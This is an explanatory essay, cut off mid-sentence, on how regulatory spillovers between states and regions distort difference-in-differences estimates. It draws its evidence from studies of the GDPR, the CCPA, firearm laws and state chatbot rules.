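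When states adopt laws at different times, other states' laws can affect a state before it passes its own. Hayato Tagawa works out what this does to the estimate in *Identification and Estimation of Staggered Difference-in-Differences with Network Spillovers*. This example uses invented figures for the share of chatbot users who see regular reminders that the chatbot isn't human. A few states passed laws in 2025, and another group adopts in 2027.

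| | 2026 | 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| States adopting in 2027 | 30% | 90% | +60 |
| States that never adopt | 30% | 50% | +20 |
| Either group, had no state ever passed such a law | 10% | 15% | +5 |

The conventional estimate is 60 − 20 = 40 points. Tagawa breaks it into four terms:

- The total effect, which is 90 − 15 = 75 points.
- Minus the effect that the 2025 laws already had on the adopting states by 2026, which is 30 − 10 = 20 points. The comparison takes 2026 as its starting point, so it misses this part.
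- Minus the growth in the spillover on the comparison states after 2026. It was 20 points in 2026 and 50 − 15 = 35 points in 2027, so it grew by 15.
- Plus any difference in the underlying trends. Here both groups would have risen by 5 points without any laws, so this is zero. If the adopting states would have risen by 8, it would add 3.

Together these give 75 − 20 − 15 + 0 = 40. The estimate is a little over half of the total effect, even though the underlying trends are parallel. It equals the direct effect if the adopting states, without laws of their own, would have ended 2027 at 50% like the rest.

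The researcher also has to decide what "without the law" means. The 75-point effect is the difference between 2027 and a world in which no state ever passed a chatbot law. Someone might instead want to know what the 2027 laws added to the 2025 ones. If the adopting states would have reached 45% with only the 2025 laws, the total effect is 45 points. Both answers are correct, so a study that reports "the total effect" is hard to use unless it specifies the comparison. Several newer estimators use splits like this one to estimate each part separately, but they require assumptions about which states' rules affect which others.

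### What a legislator, a court and Congress need

Tax credits for research show how far apart the different effects can be. By 2006, 32 states gave companies a credit for research done within their borders. Using data for 1981 to 2004, Wilson estimated in *Beggar Thy Neighbor?* (2009) that, in the long run, a 1% fall in a state's own cost of research raised research there by about 2.5%, while a 1% fall in other states' costs reduced it by about 2.5%. By these estimates, if every state cut its costs together, research in the country as a whole would hardly change. When Wilson left out other states' costs, the estimated response to a state's own cost was 2.2%, almost the same. An ordinary state comparison would therefore have shown that the credits raised research in the states that offered them, but not that this research came mostly from other states.

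A state legislator deciding whether to pass a rule needs to know its direct effect, given the laws other states have now. For research credits, that is the 2.5%. She may also care about the effects on other states, but their residents don't vote for her.

A court hearing a challenge under the Constitution's Commerce Clause needs to know how the state's rule affects other states. The Supreme Court has held that a state tax may be unlawful if in practice it discriminates against interstate commerce by giving local business an advantage, and Wilson thought that the findings raised doubts about the research credits on this ground. In its complaint against Colorado, xAI argued instead that the state's AI act burdened commerce across the country. The minus 4 does not measure a rule's effect on other states, because the change there could have been minus 2, zero or plus 2.

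Congress has two decisions to make, and each requires a different estimate. If it overrides the state rules without replacing them, it undoes their national effect, which in the hiring example could mean 24,000 more employers using AI or 16,000 fewer. If it passes a single federal rule, it needs to know what happens when every state has the rule at once. None of the effects above is that estimate, and the reason is easiest to see in markets.

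### Prices and shared markets

Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, start with an industry whose firms all sell the same product. Put numbers on it. A hundred farms each sell 100 tons of grain at $10 a ton and earn $1,000. Half of them get a better seed and harvest 110 tons. The extra grain pushes the price down to $9, so farms with the seed earn $990 and farms without it earn $900. Difference-in-differences gives a gain of $90 from the seed. Yet the farms that got it earn $10 *less* than before. If all hundred farms get the seed, the price falls further, say to $8, and each farm earns $880, a loss of $120. The comparison gets the sign wrong, both for the farms that were treated and for the industry as a whole. (This needs buyers who don't want much more grain when it gets cheaper, which is true of many foods.)

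Cigarette taxes are closer to the case of AI. Early studies compared states that raised their tax with states that didn't, and found that a $1 tax raised the shop price by about $1. But suppose manufacturers set a single national wholesale price and raise it by 3 cents when a state with a tenth of the smokers adds its tax. The shop price rises by $1.03 in that state and by 3 cents everywhere else, so the comparison gives $1. If every state added the tax, the wholesale price might rise by 30 cents and the shop price by $1.30. Minton and Mulligan note that later studies took this mechanism into account.

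Similarly, if a developer recovers the cost of the Illinois audits through one national subscription price, a comparison of prices between Illinois and Iowa will show no effect.

When the regulated state is small, it can't do much to the other states, and the estimate comes close to the effect on the treated state, according to Minton and Mulligan. But it still does not measure the effect of treating everyone. In the cigarette example, the error in the state estimate is only 3 cents, but it grows to 30 cents when the whole country adopts the tax. A small regulated state also makes the spillover harder to measure, because there is so little of it in any one place.

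Macroeconomists call a version of this the "missing intercept" problem. To study stimulus checks, for example, they compare households that received larger and smaller amounts:

change in spending = common change + slope × size of the check

The comparison gives the slope. The intercept, or common change, combines whatever else happened that year with the effect of everyone's checks on prices and wages, which also reaches households that got no check. In the hiring example, the intercept is the 6-point rise in the other states, which the three rows of the table split as 6 + 0, 8 − 2 and 4 + 2. Minton and Mulligan add that finding the policy's part of the intercept would give a researcher only the effect on those treated. Estimating the effect of a nationwide policy requires further assumptions about how the market works, such as the treated group's share of total spending.

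### The defense from firearm research

Research on state gun laws answers part of this problem. *Spillovers and Effect Attenuation in Firearm Policy Research in the United States* (Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy, 2025) starts from the fact that guns cross state lines in large numbers. In one study of 2010 to 2019, an average of 33% of the crime guns that federal agents traced in a state had come from another state. A strict law therefore does less than it would if neighboring states had it too. The estimate still correctly measures the effect the law had in that state, given other states' laws at the time. That effect is relevant to a legislator who is thinking of copying the law, because their state will have open borders too.

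I think the argument is right about guns coming in, which Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy call "bypass". The equivalent for AI rules is circumvention. If teenagers in Denver use a VPN to reach the unrestricted chatbot, Colorado's law protects fewer of them, and a study should count that as part of the law's effect. The study has to measure what teenagers do, for example with a survey, because the operator's location records would place these teenagers outside Colorado.

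The argument doesn't cover rules that change outcomes in the comparison states, as Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy acknowledge. They think this is less likely for guns, because the states that tighten their laws mostly had strict ones already and weren't supplying many guns to the others. There is no similar reason to expect less spillover from AI rules. An operator that wants customers in California and New York may well change its chatbot for everyone, so outcomes in other states can change even if their laws don't. If operators complied fully nationwide, the rule's direct effect might be minus 6 points while the estimate is zero.

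Even when a rule doesn't affect the comparison states, the estimate of its effect is specific to one state at one time. Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy point out that the same gun law could have a larger or smaller effect in a state with different neighbors. Gun laws change slowly enough for an estimate from a few years ago to be a fair guide. Chatbot laws are spreading much faster, so an estimate of a 2026 law's direct effect may be out of date by the time another legislature reads it.

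The biggest difference is in what a weak result implies for a national law. For guns, Kennedy-Shaffer and Kennedy worry that legislators will drop a good policy because one state's results look weak, even though nationwide adoption would cut off the supply of guns from neighboring states and could make the effect noticeably larger. A small estimate for an AI rule could likewise mean that users are getting around the rule through other states. But it could also mean that firms already apply the rule everywhere, in which case a federal version would add almost nothing to what the first state's law has done. These explanations call for opposite decisions in Congress, and the estimate alone can't distinguish between them.

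## Privacy laws: what comparisons between regions found

Economists have studied privacy laws for years and have often worried about their control groups, so this research offers some evidence on how far spillovers distort estimates.

Most of the research is on two laws. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It requires firms to have a legal basis, such as the person's consent, for handling personal data. Regulators can fine a firm up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) took effect on 1 January 2020 and lets Californians see the data that firms hold on them, have it deleted and refuse its sale.

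Johnson (2022) explains in *Economic Research on Privacy Regulation*, a review of the field, that it is hard to find a control group the GDPR did not affect. The law covers foreign firms that target people in the EU, so a Canadian online shop that ships to France must comply. Many other firms may have found it cheaper to treat all their customers alike. And because the rules began to apply in every EU country on the same day, any other shock that hit Europe in mid-2018 would look like an effect of the law.

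### Comparing websites with themselves a year earlier

*Regulating Privacy Online*, by Goldberg, Johnson (who also wrote the review) and Shriver, got around the shortage by using the previous year as the control group. It used data from 1,084 "dashboards", the accounts through which websites track their visits and sales with Adobe's software. For each dashboard, it compared the change in traffic from EU users after 25 May 2018 with the change after the same week of 2017. Pageviews fell by 11.7%. Revenue, measured only for the 353 dashboards of online shops, fell by 13.3%.

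These declines are in the activity Adobe recorded. After the GDPR, some visitors refused consent and disappeared from the data, even if they browsed and bought as before. Goldberg and colleagues could therefore only set bounds on the real loss, and Johnson's review gives their lower bound as about 0.5%.

The GDPR could hardly have affected the 2017 data, since most websites waited until the deadline to change anything. But comparing 2018 with 2017 counts the effects of everything else that happened in 2018 as effects of the law. Goldberg and colleagues therefore tried using the same websites' North American users in 2018 as the control group. In a triple difference, they subtracted the change between 2017 and 2018 for North American users from the change for European users. They also built a synthetic control from the 2017 dashboards.

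If the preferred estimate is the law's total effect, and the North American users caught part of that effect, the formula from the previous section gives the size of the spillover:

spillover as a share of the total effect = 1 − (estimate with the other control group ÷ preferred estimate)

For pageviews and the triple difference, that is 1 − 5.44/11.67, or 53%. The table does the same for every design.

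| Design | Control group | Pageviews | Implied spillover share | Revenue | Implied spillover share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | EU users, 2017 | −11.7% | | −13.3% | |
| North American controls | North American users, 2018 | −8.1% | 31% | −5.6% | 58% |
| Triple difference | EU users in 2017, North American users in both years | −5.4% | 53% | −13.9% | −5% |
| Synthetic control | Weighted mix of EU users, 2017 | −8.7% | 25% | −1.4% | 89% |

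Goldberg and colleagues cite the lower of the two North American estimates for each outcome, 5.4% for pageviews and 5.6% for revenue, as evidence that the GDPR spilled over onto North American traffic.

### Is the gap really a spillover?

The control group in the table's last row comes entirely from 2017, so it can contain almost no spillover, yet the same arithmetic gives spillovers of 25% and 89%. Those gaps come from the choice of weights, so an estimate can evidently shrink from 13.3% to 1.4% without spillovers. The revenue figure is also fragile. When Goldberg and colleagues ran the synthetic control on randomly chosen groups of 2017 dashboards, 22.4% of the runs produced a result as extreme as the real one, compared with 0.2% for pageviews.

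The time of year is a simpler explanation for the 5.6%. In 2017, with no GDPR in force, European revenue at these shops rose by about 10% relative to North American revenue after late May. In 2018 it fell by 5.6%. Compared with the 2017 gain, the shortfall is about 14%, almost exactly the triple-difference estimate. Pageviews have the opposite seasonal pattern and normally fall by about 3.5% in Europe relative to North America at that time of year. So the 8.1% overstates the relative fall in pageviews and the 5.6% understates the relative fall in revenue, and neither figure is much evidence about spillovers.

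The remaining comparison is the triple difference, which removes seasonal effects. Its revenue estimate is slightly larger than the preferred one, so there is nothing to explain. North American revenue rose by about 3% relative to 2017, but with a standard error of 4 points, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from a 5% fall to an 11% rise.

Pageviews are different. North American pageviews fell by about 6.5% relative to 2017, which is more than chance would easily produce. A spillover would do that. So would anything else that cut web traffic on both continents in 2018, such as people moving from websites to apps. A worldwide shock would have lowered European pageviews as well, so whatever part of the fall it explains has to come off the law's effect. As in the hiring example, the measured changes fit many combinations:

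| Cause of the North American fall | Total effect on EU pageviews | Spillover | Spillover share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely a worldwide shock | −5.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Half shock, half spillover | −8.6% | −3.3% | 38% |
| Entirely spillover | −11.7% | −6.5% | a little over half |

(If worldwide traffic would otherwise have grown, the spillover would be larger still.)

The revenue result counts somewhat against the spillover reading. The obvious way for the GDPR to lower recorded North American traffic is a consent notice that a website shows to everybody. Adobe's records would then miss both the pageviews and the purchases of visitors who refuse consent, so recorded revenue should have fallen too, at least a little. But the revenue figures cover only the 353 shops, while the pageview figures cover all 1,084 dashboards. Perhaps news sites showed the notice to everyone and shops, which had more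 to lose, did not. North American pageviews for the shops alone would help to decide this, but Goldberg and colleagues report pageviews for them only in Europe (down 11.2%, much like the full sample).

So for pageviews the spillover could be anywhere from nothing to half of the law's effect or more, and for revenue there is no sign of one. The evidence for the European fall is stronger. Goldberg and colleagues find no such fall when they rerun the analysis as if the law had started on each of eight earlier dates. The fall grows to about 16% for both pageviews and revenue when they leave out the four weeks on either side of the deadline, possibly because some websites complied late.

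### Using American audiences as the control group

*The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation on Online Usage Behavior* (Miller, Schmitt and Skiera, 2024) follows the effect for longer and observes the control group both before and after the law. It uses traffic estimates from the measurement firm SimilarWeb for 6,286 websites between July 2017 and December 2019, and splits each site's audience into EU users and others. The GDPR protects EU users on any website and all users of websites based in the EU. The control group is therefore the non-EU audiences of non-EU websites. There are 1,701 of these, most of them American.

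Miller and colleagues then gave each of the 7,982 regulated audiences its own synthetic control, built from the five control audiences in the same industry whose visits had tracked its own most closely before the law. They found that the GDPR had lowered weekly visits by 4.9% after three months and by 10.0% after 18 months. By then, the smallest tenth of websites had lost 21.5% of their visits, compared with 9.0% for the largest tenth.

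A non-EU website that applied the GDPR to its American users would contaminate this control group. Miller and colleagues accept that some did, but argue that the spillover was small, was gone after 18 months, and if anything made their estimates too low. For example, they inspected 85 control websites and found that only five had changed their privacy settings for non-EU visitors.

The claim that the spillover vanished depends on comparing non-EU websites that have many European users with those that have few. The websites with many European users have more reason to comply everywhere.

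| Effect of the GDPR on visits | After 3 months | After 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Few EU users | −3.9% | −8.6% |
| Many EU users | −0.2% | −5.1% |
| Gap | 3.7 points | 3.5 points |

Miller and colleagues point out that the gap was statistically significant at three months (p = 0.01) but not at 18 months (p = 0.08). The gap hardly changed, though, going from 3.7 points in August 2018 to 3.5 points in late 2019. It lost significance because results for individual websites had become more scattered. If the earlier gap is evidence of a spillover, the later one is nearly as good evidence. The test is also indirect, because the five controls for a website are usually the audiences of other websites, whose compliance may have little to do with the first website's share of European users.

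The claim about the direction of the bias is less certain. It holds if compliance is the only way the law's effects reach the control group. But in the raw numbers behind another of the paper's checks, Europeans' average weekly visits to non-EU websites fell by 0.7% after the law, while Americans' visits to the same kind of website rose by 10.7%. Almost all of the difference comes from growth in the control group, the Americans. Over the same period, Americans' visits to EU websites fell by 10.2%.

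Ordinary growth in American web use could explain the rise. So could displacement, if Americans left European sites, with their new consent notices, for American ones. Miller and colleagues doubt that people used the internet less because of the GDPR, and think that users moved their time to sites they trusted. If some of that time went to the control websites, the estimated loss is too large. Compliance biases the estimate in the opposite direction, so the true loss could be larger or smaller than 10.0%.

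Other traffic estimates disagree. Johnson's review lists four results: a real loss of at least 0.5% from Goldberg and colleagues, 5% to 10% in an earlier version of the Miller study, 15% in a third study, and a fourth in which traffic hardly changed. Part of the disagreement is about measurement, since Johnson finds it unclear how SimilarWeb counts people who refuse consent. In response, Miller and colleagues compare SimilarWeb's figures with German data that don't depend on consent. Across the same 65 websites, the three-month fall in page impressions was 3.5% in the German data and 1.3% in SimilarWeb's, a difference they found statistically insignificant.

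### Investment, profits and data centers

The GDPR's other outcomes have similar problems, and which way the bias runs depends on the outcome. Jia, Jin and Wagman, for instance, found that the number of venture capital deals for EU technology firms fell by 26% relative to the United States. Money moves easily between the two. If investors who avoided Europe put their money into American start-ups, the fall looks too large, and if they became wary of data businesses everywhere, it looks too small. (Johnson's review gives these directions the other way round, which is right only if a smaller fall counts as an "overestimate" because −20 is a higher number than −26.)

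| Outcome | Estimated effect | Compared with | Possible spillover | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venture deals | −26% | Mainly US deals | Investors switch to the US | Fall looks too large |
| Profit margins in data-heavy industries | −1.9% | US firms | US firms with EU customers also pay to comply | Fall looks too small |
| New content on news sites | No change | US news sites | US publishers also lose tracking data | A real loss could look like zero |

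Some researchers treat a firm's exposure to the GDPR as a matter of degree. Chen, Frey and Presidente measured the share of its output that each industry in 61 countries sold to the EU, and compared more exposed firms with less exposed ones. An American exporter counts as partly treated under this method. The method still misses firms with no European sales that changed their practices anyway, because their software suppliers had or because the GDPR had become the norm. The 2022 version of their paper found that exposed firms lost both profits and sales. By 2024, Frey and Presidente were reporting a 2.1% fall in technology firms' profits and no fall in sales.

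That later figure appears in CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a discussion paper from the French privacy regulator. CNIL repeats Johnson's warning that the control group has to be unaffected, and adds that researchers often can't separate the law's effects from those of large companies acting on its behalf. For example, CNIL thinks research on mobile apps after the GDPR really measured what Google did in its app store. If so, this matters for comparisons between regions too, because a change to the store's rules can reach developers in every country at once.

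CNIL, which enforces the GDPR in France, uses the research to argue that the law's costs have been lower than industry says. Part of its evidence is that European content providers did no worse than American ones. But if companies complied with the law worldwide, European providers would do no worse even if the law had hurt both groups. The paper's warning about control groups applies at least as much to its reassuring findings as to the alarming ones.

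Kässi and Lehdonvirta (2026), in *The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography*, tested for displacement directly by asking whether countries that restrict sending personal data abroad get more data centers. They identified when the first law at least as strict as the GDPR was introduced in 63 countries, then compared data center openings before and after that date with openings in countries that had no such law yet. Openings rose on average, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The rise was statistically significant in larger economies. This seems at odds with earlier findings that the GDPR reduced firms' use of computing power. Kässi and Lehdonvirta reconcile the two with a model in which firms compute less in total but must do more of it domestically.

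Suppose a law draws ten data centers to the country that passed it, and they would otherwise have gone to a hundred comparison countries. Each comparison country loses a tenth of a data center on average. The comparison then gives an estimated effect of 10.1 data centers, which is close to the true gain of ten for the country with the law, but the world total has not changed. Kässi and Lehdonvirta tested for losses among countries in the same region and found none. This evidence is useful but limited, because no data center opened in 73% of the country-years in their data, so small losses would be hard to detect, and a regional test would miss losses in a distant hub such as the United States.

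### Did Californians shop less?

American privacy laws are closer to state AI rules, since they cover some people and not others within one country, where most people deal with the same firms. *Privacy Regulation and Its Unintended Consequence on Consumption Behaviors* (Bae, Mayya and Nian, 2023) presents this as an advantage, arguing that the GDPR spills over worldwide while the CCPA is confined to California, so neighboring states can serve as clean controls.

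A study of California's privacy law used card and bank transactions from 2019 and 2020 for 47,133 Californians and 54,256 people in Arizona, Nevada, Oregon and Washington. After the researchers matched the two groups on income and shopping habits, they found that Californians' purchases fell by about $94 a month, or 4.3%, relative to their neighbors', and that the value of goods they returned rose by 3.0%. The researchers' explanation is that firms collected less data, so advertisements and recommendations got worse and people bought fewer things that suited them.

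The evidence for this explanation undermines the comparison between California and Nevada. Bae and colleagues found that firms large enough to fall under the CCPA cut the number of advertising technologies on their websites by about one, from an average of nearly eight. They also noted that Best Buy had removed its "Frequently Bought Together" section from product pages and that Amazon had stopped sorting ratings by customer group. These changes appear to apply to the whole website, which Nevadans also use, so worse recommendations can't explain why Californians would buy less than Nevadans.

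If the law worked that way, the comparison subtracted most of its effect, and 4.3% is too small. *Consumer Privacy and Value of Consumer Data* (Canayaz, Kantorovitch and Mihet, 2022) cites an industry survey in which 60% of responding firms gave people outside California the same rights. If the law's effect outside California were also 60% of its effect on Californians, the 4.3% would be the remaining 40%, and the CCPA would have cut Californians' spending by nearly 11%. A cut that large is hard to believe, because only 1% to 5% of consumers opted out of the sale of their data under the law, according to the same survey.

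More likely, something other than the law produced part of the gap. The Covid pandemic covered ten of the twelve months after the CCPA began, and California and its neighbors experienced it differently. The estimate barely changed when Bae and colleagues controlled for stay-at-home orders and case rates, but those controls don't capture how cautious people were or how many tourists and workers stayed away. The groups' spending moved together throughout 2019, but that doesn't show it would have kept doing so during the pandemic without the law.

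The estimate could also be too large. Advertisers who found Californians harder to target may have spent more of their budgets on people in other states. Purchases in Nevada would then rise because of the CCPA, and the comparison would count that rise as a loss in California.

### Did people share more data?

*In Privacy We Trust* (Demirci, Israeli and Ascarza, 2025) studied two later laws, California's Privacy Rights Act, which strengthened the CCPA, and Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act. Both took effect on 1 January 2023. The researchers followed 15,806 new users for 21 weeks on an app that pays small rewards for uploading shopping receipts.

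Demirci and colleagues mainly use synthetic difference-in-differences, which weights the users in other states so that their uploads track those in California and Virginia before the laws. By this estimate, uploads in the two states rose by 9.2%, about 0.4 extra receipts per user per week. A different method, which balances the groups on their characteristics, gives a rise of 5.4%. They conclude that the laws made people trust the app more.

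The app updated its privacy controls for users in every state when the laws took effect, though it gave Californians an extra section on their rights. If the new controls raised trust in Ohio, they raised it in the comparison group, which on its own would make the 9.2% too small. The 9.2% is closer to the effect of the state-specific notices, plus whatever people had heard about their new rights, than to the effect of all the changes together.

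Demirci and colleagues consider a different possible spillover, in which news of the laws made people in other states more worried about privacy and, without legal protection, they shared less. They say this would make their estimate conservative, but it would make the estimate too high. Suppose the laws raised uploads by 6% in California and Virginia and publicity lowered them by 3% elsewhere. The comparison would give about 9%. They found that people in other states did not search the internet more for privacy topics around that date, which makes this spillover less likely.

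Their own results suggest, though, that a privacy law could affect people in other states without any firm's involvement. People in California and Virginia also became more willing to answer a national government survey on household spending, which the state laws don't cover. If a law can change attitudes toward data collection it doesn't regulate, it might also change attitudes in other states. In addition, a few comparison states had already passed privacy laws of their own. Johnson's review lists Colorado, Connecticut and Utah among the states that had done so by 2022. Their laws took effect later in 2023, so residents and firms there may already have been adjusting.

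The estimate also depends on which users the method uses to predict what would have happened without the laws. When Demirci and colleagues split the sample, the rise was 6.8% among people who had uploaded few receipts before the laws and 0.6% among those who had uploaded many. The rise for everyone was 9.2%, higher than both, whereas an ordinary average would fall between them. This can happen because the method chooses new weights for the comparison users each time, which suggests that a few percentage points of the 9.2% depend on the weighting.

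### Comparing firms instead of states

Canayaz and colleagues compared firms rather than states. They compared firms that make products for voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which can collect a lot of personal data, with other firms in the same industries before and after the CCPA. The voice firms' return on assets (profit relative to the size of the business) was 1.59% lower after the law. The drop was as much as 2.87% for voice firms with little customer data of their own, which the researchers inferred from few or poor product reviews.

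Nationwide compliance is less of a problem for this design than for a comparison of Californians with Nevadans, because a voice firm's profits reflect the entire cost of changing its product for the whole country. But many of the comparison firms also do business in California and have to obey the same law. When the law reduces their profits too, the estimate is too small, because it measures only the additional harm to firms that depend on voice data.

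Competition could make the estimate too large. In Canayaz and colleagues' model, a law that makes data expensive to trade hurts firms that must buy it and does the least harm to firms with many customers of their own. They think firms rich in data gained market share as a result. If a small voice firm loses a customer to such a rival in the comparison group, the comparison counts that customer twice, as the voice firm's loss and as the rival's gain. An AI rule that is harder on small developers than on large ones would create the same double counting in comparisons of companies that build on AI and compete for the same users.

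## Do firms apply one place's rule everywhere?

Researchers can also look for spillovers directly by checking what firms do for customers the rule doesn't protect. For example, an American website that gives Americans the GDPR's rights is applying European law where it isn't required.

Legal scholars have long expected firms to apply one place's rule everywhere. Their standard example is that carmakers build every car to California's stricter emission limits because making two versions costs more than making one. Frankenreiter's *Cost-Based California Effects* casts doubt on even this example, noting that in 2020 California's motor vehicle department was still telling buyers that many manufacturers made vehicles that met federal limits but not California's.

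### What 693 privacy policies promised

Frankenreiter gathered weekly copies of the privacy policies of 693 websites from late November 2017 to October 2019. Of the websites, 357 were popular American sites run by firms outside the EU, and 336 were popular in Germany or Britain.

The American policies also grew when the GDPR took effect in May 2018. Between early April and early July, they lengthened by 17% on average, and half of them gained at least 10% new text. But text about the GDPR doesn't necessarily benefit Americans. Pinterest's American policy, for example, listed the rights to see, correct and delete one's data after the words "If you're an EEA user", meaning someone in the EU or three neighboring countries.

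Counting words can't detect that, so Frankenreiter also used a sample of policies coded by hand. The coders checked each policy for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased, and marked each as present, absent, or present only for Europeans.

| October 2018 | Average score out of 9 | Sites meeting more than half |
|---|---|---|
| Americans on American sites | 1.23 | 10 of 150 |
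| Europeans on the same sites | 2.98 | 52 of 150 |
| Europeans on European sites | 6.13 | 73 of 96 |

6.7% of the American sites promised Americans most of what the GDPR requires. That figure is low partly because most of the 150 sites didn't promise that much to Europeans either. Of the 52 that did, about one in five extended the promise to Americans. Amazon, by contrast, rewrote its European policies that May but left its American one alone.

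Frankenreiter then asked why some firms complied everywhere. The cost of running two versions is one possible reason, but a firm may also extend strict terms because customers elsewhere like them, or because it hopes to persuade other governments that they needn't legislate. If cost were the main reason, small sites should comply worldwide more often than large ones, because separating customers by location costs a small site nearly as much as a large one but lets it freely use far fewer people's data. Sites with a high share of European visitors should too, since they have fewer other customers to extend the rules to.

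Neither pattern appeared among the 70 sites that had strengthened their policies. The share of European visitors made no clear difference, and larger sites were more likely to treat everyone alike. The model's estimated chance of this was 23.5% for an online shop with 22 million monthly visitors, 40% for a similar shop with 113 million, and 81% for a dating site with 22 million, where users presumably care a lot about privacy. Seventy sites is a small sample, but the results fit explanations based on reputation and politics better than one based on cost.

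The motive matters for state comparisons because a firm can easily withdraw what it gave voluntarily. In April 2018 Airbnb's American policy let anyone ask for their data to be erased. In January 2019 Airbnb limited that right to "certain jurisdictions". Someone comparing Europeans with Americans on it would have found no difference in 2018 and a difference in 2019, though the law hadn't changed.

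### Opt-out links and tracking code

Firms seem to have applied California's privacy law much more widely across state lines. In *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*, Tran, Mehrotra, Frankenreiter and colleagues (2024) checked 1,016 popular websites twice a month from January to July 2023. They used a VPN to appear to be in California, Virginia, Colorado, Illinois and, from February, Utah. They looked for the link California requires, which lets people stop a firm from selling or sharing their data. Virginia, Colorado and Utah had passed weaker laws that didn't require a particular link, and Illinois had no comparable law.

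Of the 581 sites that showed the link in at least one state, 453 (78%) showed it in all five. Another 55 showed it only in California and Virginia, 25 only in those two and Colorado, and 9 only in California.

Comparing California with Illinois in 2023 would have given an estimate of only about a fifth of the law's effect in California. About 57% of the 1,016 sites showed the link in California, and few if any would have done so without the law, so the law's total effect there was close to 57 percentage points. But only 10% to 13% of the sites showed the link in California and not in Illinois.

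Sites that treat customers differently by place seem to follow existing divisions, such as language. Hosseini, Utz and colleagues, in *A Bilingual Longitudinal Analysis of Privacy Policies*, found that firms outside the United States adopted California's terms in their English-language policies but not in their German ones. A firm with a separate German policy can leave California's terms out of it without extra work. Firms mostly use one English policy for all American states, so a rule probably spreads more easily from California to Ohio than from the European Union to California.

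Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, looked at code instead of text. When a web page loads, it usually contacts other companies' servers for things like advertising, visitor statistics and video. The researchers counted these outside domains for 110,706 websites, from a year before the GDPR took effect to six months after, and estimated how much the number fell when it did.

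| Website based in | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
| EU | Non-EU | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Non-EU | EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Non-EU | Non-EU | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The sites in the last row had no legal duty to change anything, yet their drop was 29% as large as the drop in the first row. Anyone who used them as the control group would have estimated a fall of 5.4% instead of 7.6%.

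Peukert and colleagues are cautious about calling this a causal effect because they had no untouched control either. They found no significant change at piracy websites, whose operators probably don't worry much about privacy law. That counts against a worldwide shock as the cause. The drop outside the EU was also short-lived. By November 2018, the sites in the last row were contacting more outside domains than before the law.

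The 7.6% may be too low. The computers that collected the data were in California, so they recorded what each site did when a Californian visited. A European site that had cut tracking only for its European visitors would have looked unchanged. Peukert and colleagues repeated the analysis with data from the browsers of users in the EU and the United States, and again found that sites in both places had cut tracking.

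### Counting firms or counting users

The spillover looks like a fifth, 29% or 78%, depending on the study. The estimates differ partly because the studies looked at different duties. A firm can limit a right to erasure to people in one place with one sentence, whereas removing an advertising company's code from a page tends to change the page for everyone. A link at the bottom of a page is easy to show to everyone. The dates matter too, since by 2023 several states had privacy laws and a firm had more reason to treat their residents alike.

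The figures also count every website equally, though websites differ enormously in size. Frankenreiter found that few firms complied with the GDPR worldwide, but four of the five biggest online companies did, including Google and Facebook. Suppose five sites get 100 million visits a month each and apply a rule everywhere, while 95 sites get a million visits each and don't. Then 5% of the sites apply the rule everywhere, but they receive 500 million of the 595 million visits, or 84%.

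Weighting websites by traffic can also shrink the estimate of a spillover. In Peukert and colleagues' data, less popular websites made most of the cuts, and websites in the world's top 1,000 based outside the EU hardly cut back. Weighted by traffic, the 2.2% estimate would probably be close to zero.

Whether a spillover estimate should weight firms by customers or count them equally depends on the outcome being studied. Firms with the most customers have the most influence on how many of a state's residents saw a notice, so a study of that number needs an estimate weighted by customers. The industry survey in which 60% of firms extended California's privacy rights to everyone doesn't provide one, because the other 40% could have most of the customers or almost none. For a study of what compliance costs a typical small business, counting firms equally is better.

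### What firms promise and what they do

Frankenreiter argues that a privacy policy is a fairly good guide to what a firm does, since American regulators can penalize a firm that treats people worse than its policy says. The privacy professionals Frankenreiter interviewed also dismissed the idea that firms quietly give Americans rights they have promised only to Europeans.

A firm's privacy policy doesn't always show how it treats users in different places. In 2018 Facebook adopted one privacy policy for the world and said it would use facial recognition only if users turned it on. Europeans did have to turn it on, but it was on by default for many Americans, according to a later US government complaint. A study of policy texts would count Facebook as treating everyone alike. Such a study would also miss the fall in tracking code if firms removed the code without rewriting their policies.

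Similarly, a site may show a privacy link to people who can't use it to opt out. Walmart showed its link to visitors in Illinois, but when Tran and colleagues clicked it and chose Illinois as their state of residence, Walmart told them that such requests weren't available there. They didn't test how many other sites did this, because completing an opt-out is hard to automate. The 78% is therefore the share of sites that showed the link everywhere, and the share that let everyone opt out is probably lower.

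### Two responses to Illinois

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires private firms to get informed consent before they collect data such as fingerprints or face scans. Google's Nest home cameras can learn to recognize familiar faces, but Google responded to the law by not offering that feature in Illinois.

Clearview AI sells a face-search tool built on billions of images that it took from social media without permission. In May 2020 it said in an Illinois court filing that it was cancelling the accounts of every customer not connected to law enforcement or another government body. Hartzog's *BIPA* describes this as ending contracts with private clients based in Illinois, but the passage it quotes from the filing isn't limited to Illinois. The filing is also evidence only of what Clearview promised, and the company had good reason to sound thorough because it was trying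 to avoid an injunction and large damages.

Google can tell which home cameras are in Illinois, because each camera stays in one place and its owner has an account. Clearview would struggle to tell which people in its database live there, because most of them never dealt with the company. Even if Clearview had dropped its Illinois clients, a shop in Texas could still have searched for an Illinois resident's face.

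Clearview also faced a greater legal threat in Illinois than in other states with biometric laws. Texas and Washington leave enforcement to their attorneys general, while Illinois lets people sue firms directly. In 2019 the state's supreme court ruled that people can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Hartzog thinks that only such lawsuits have really deterred companies.

Comparing Illinois with Indiana would give a good estimate of how much the law reduced face recognition on home cameras. But it would show no effect on private use of Clearview, even if the law had ended that use in both states.

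### When nationwide compliance pays

A firm gains from applying a rule everywhere when

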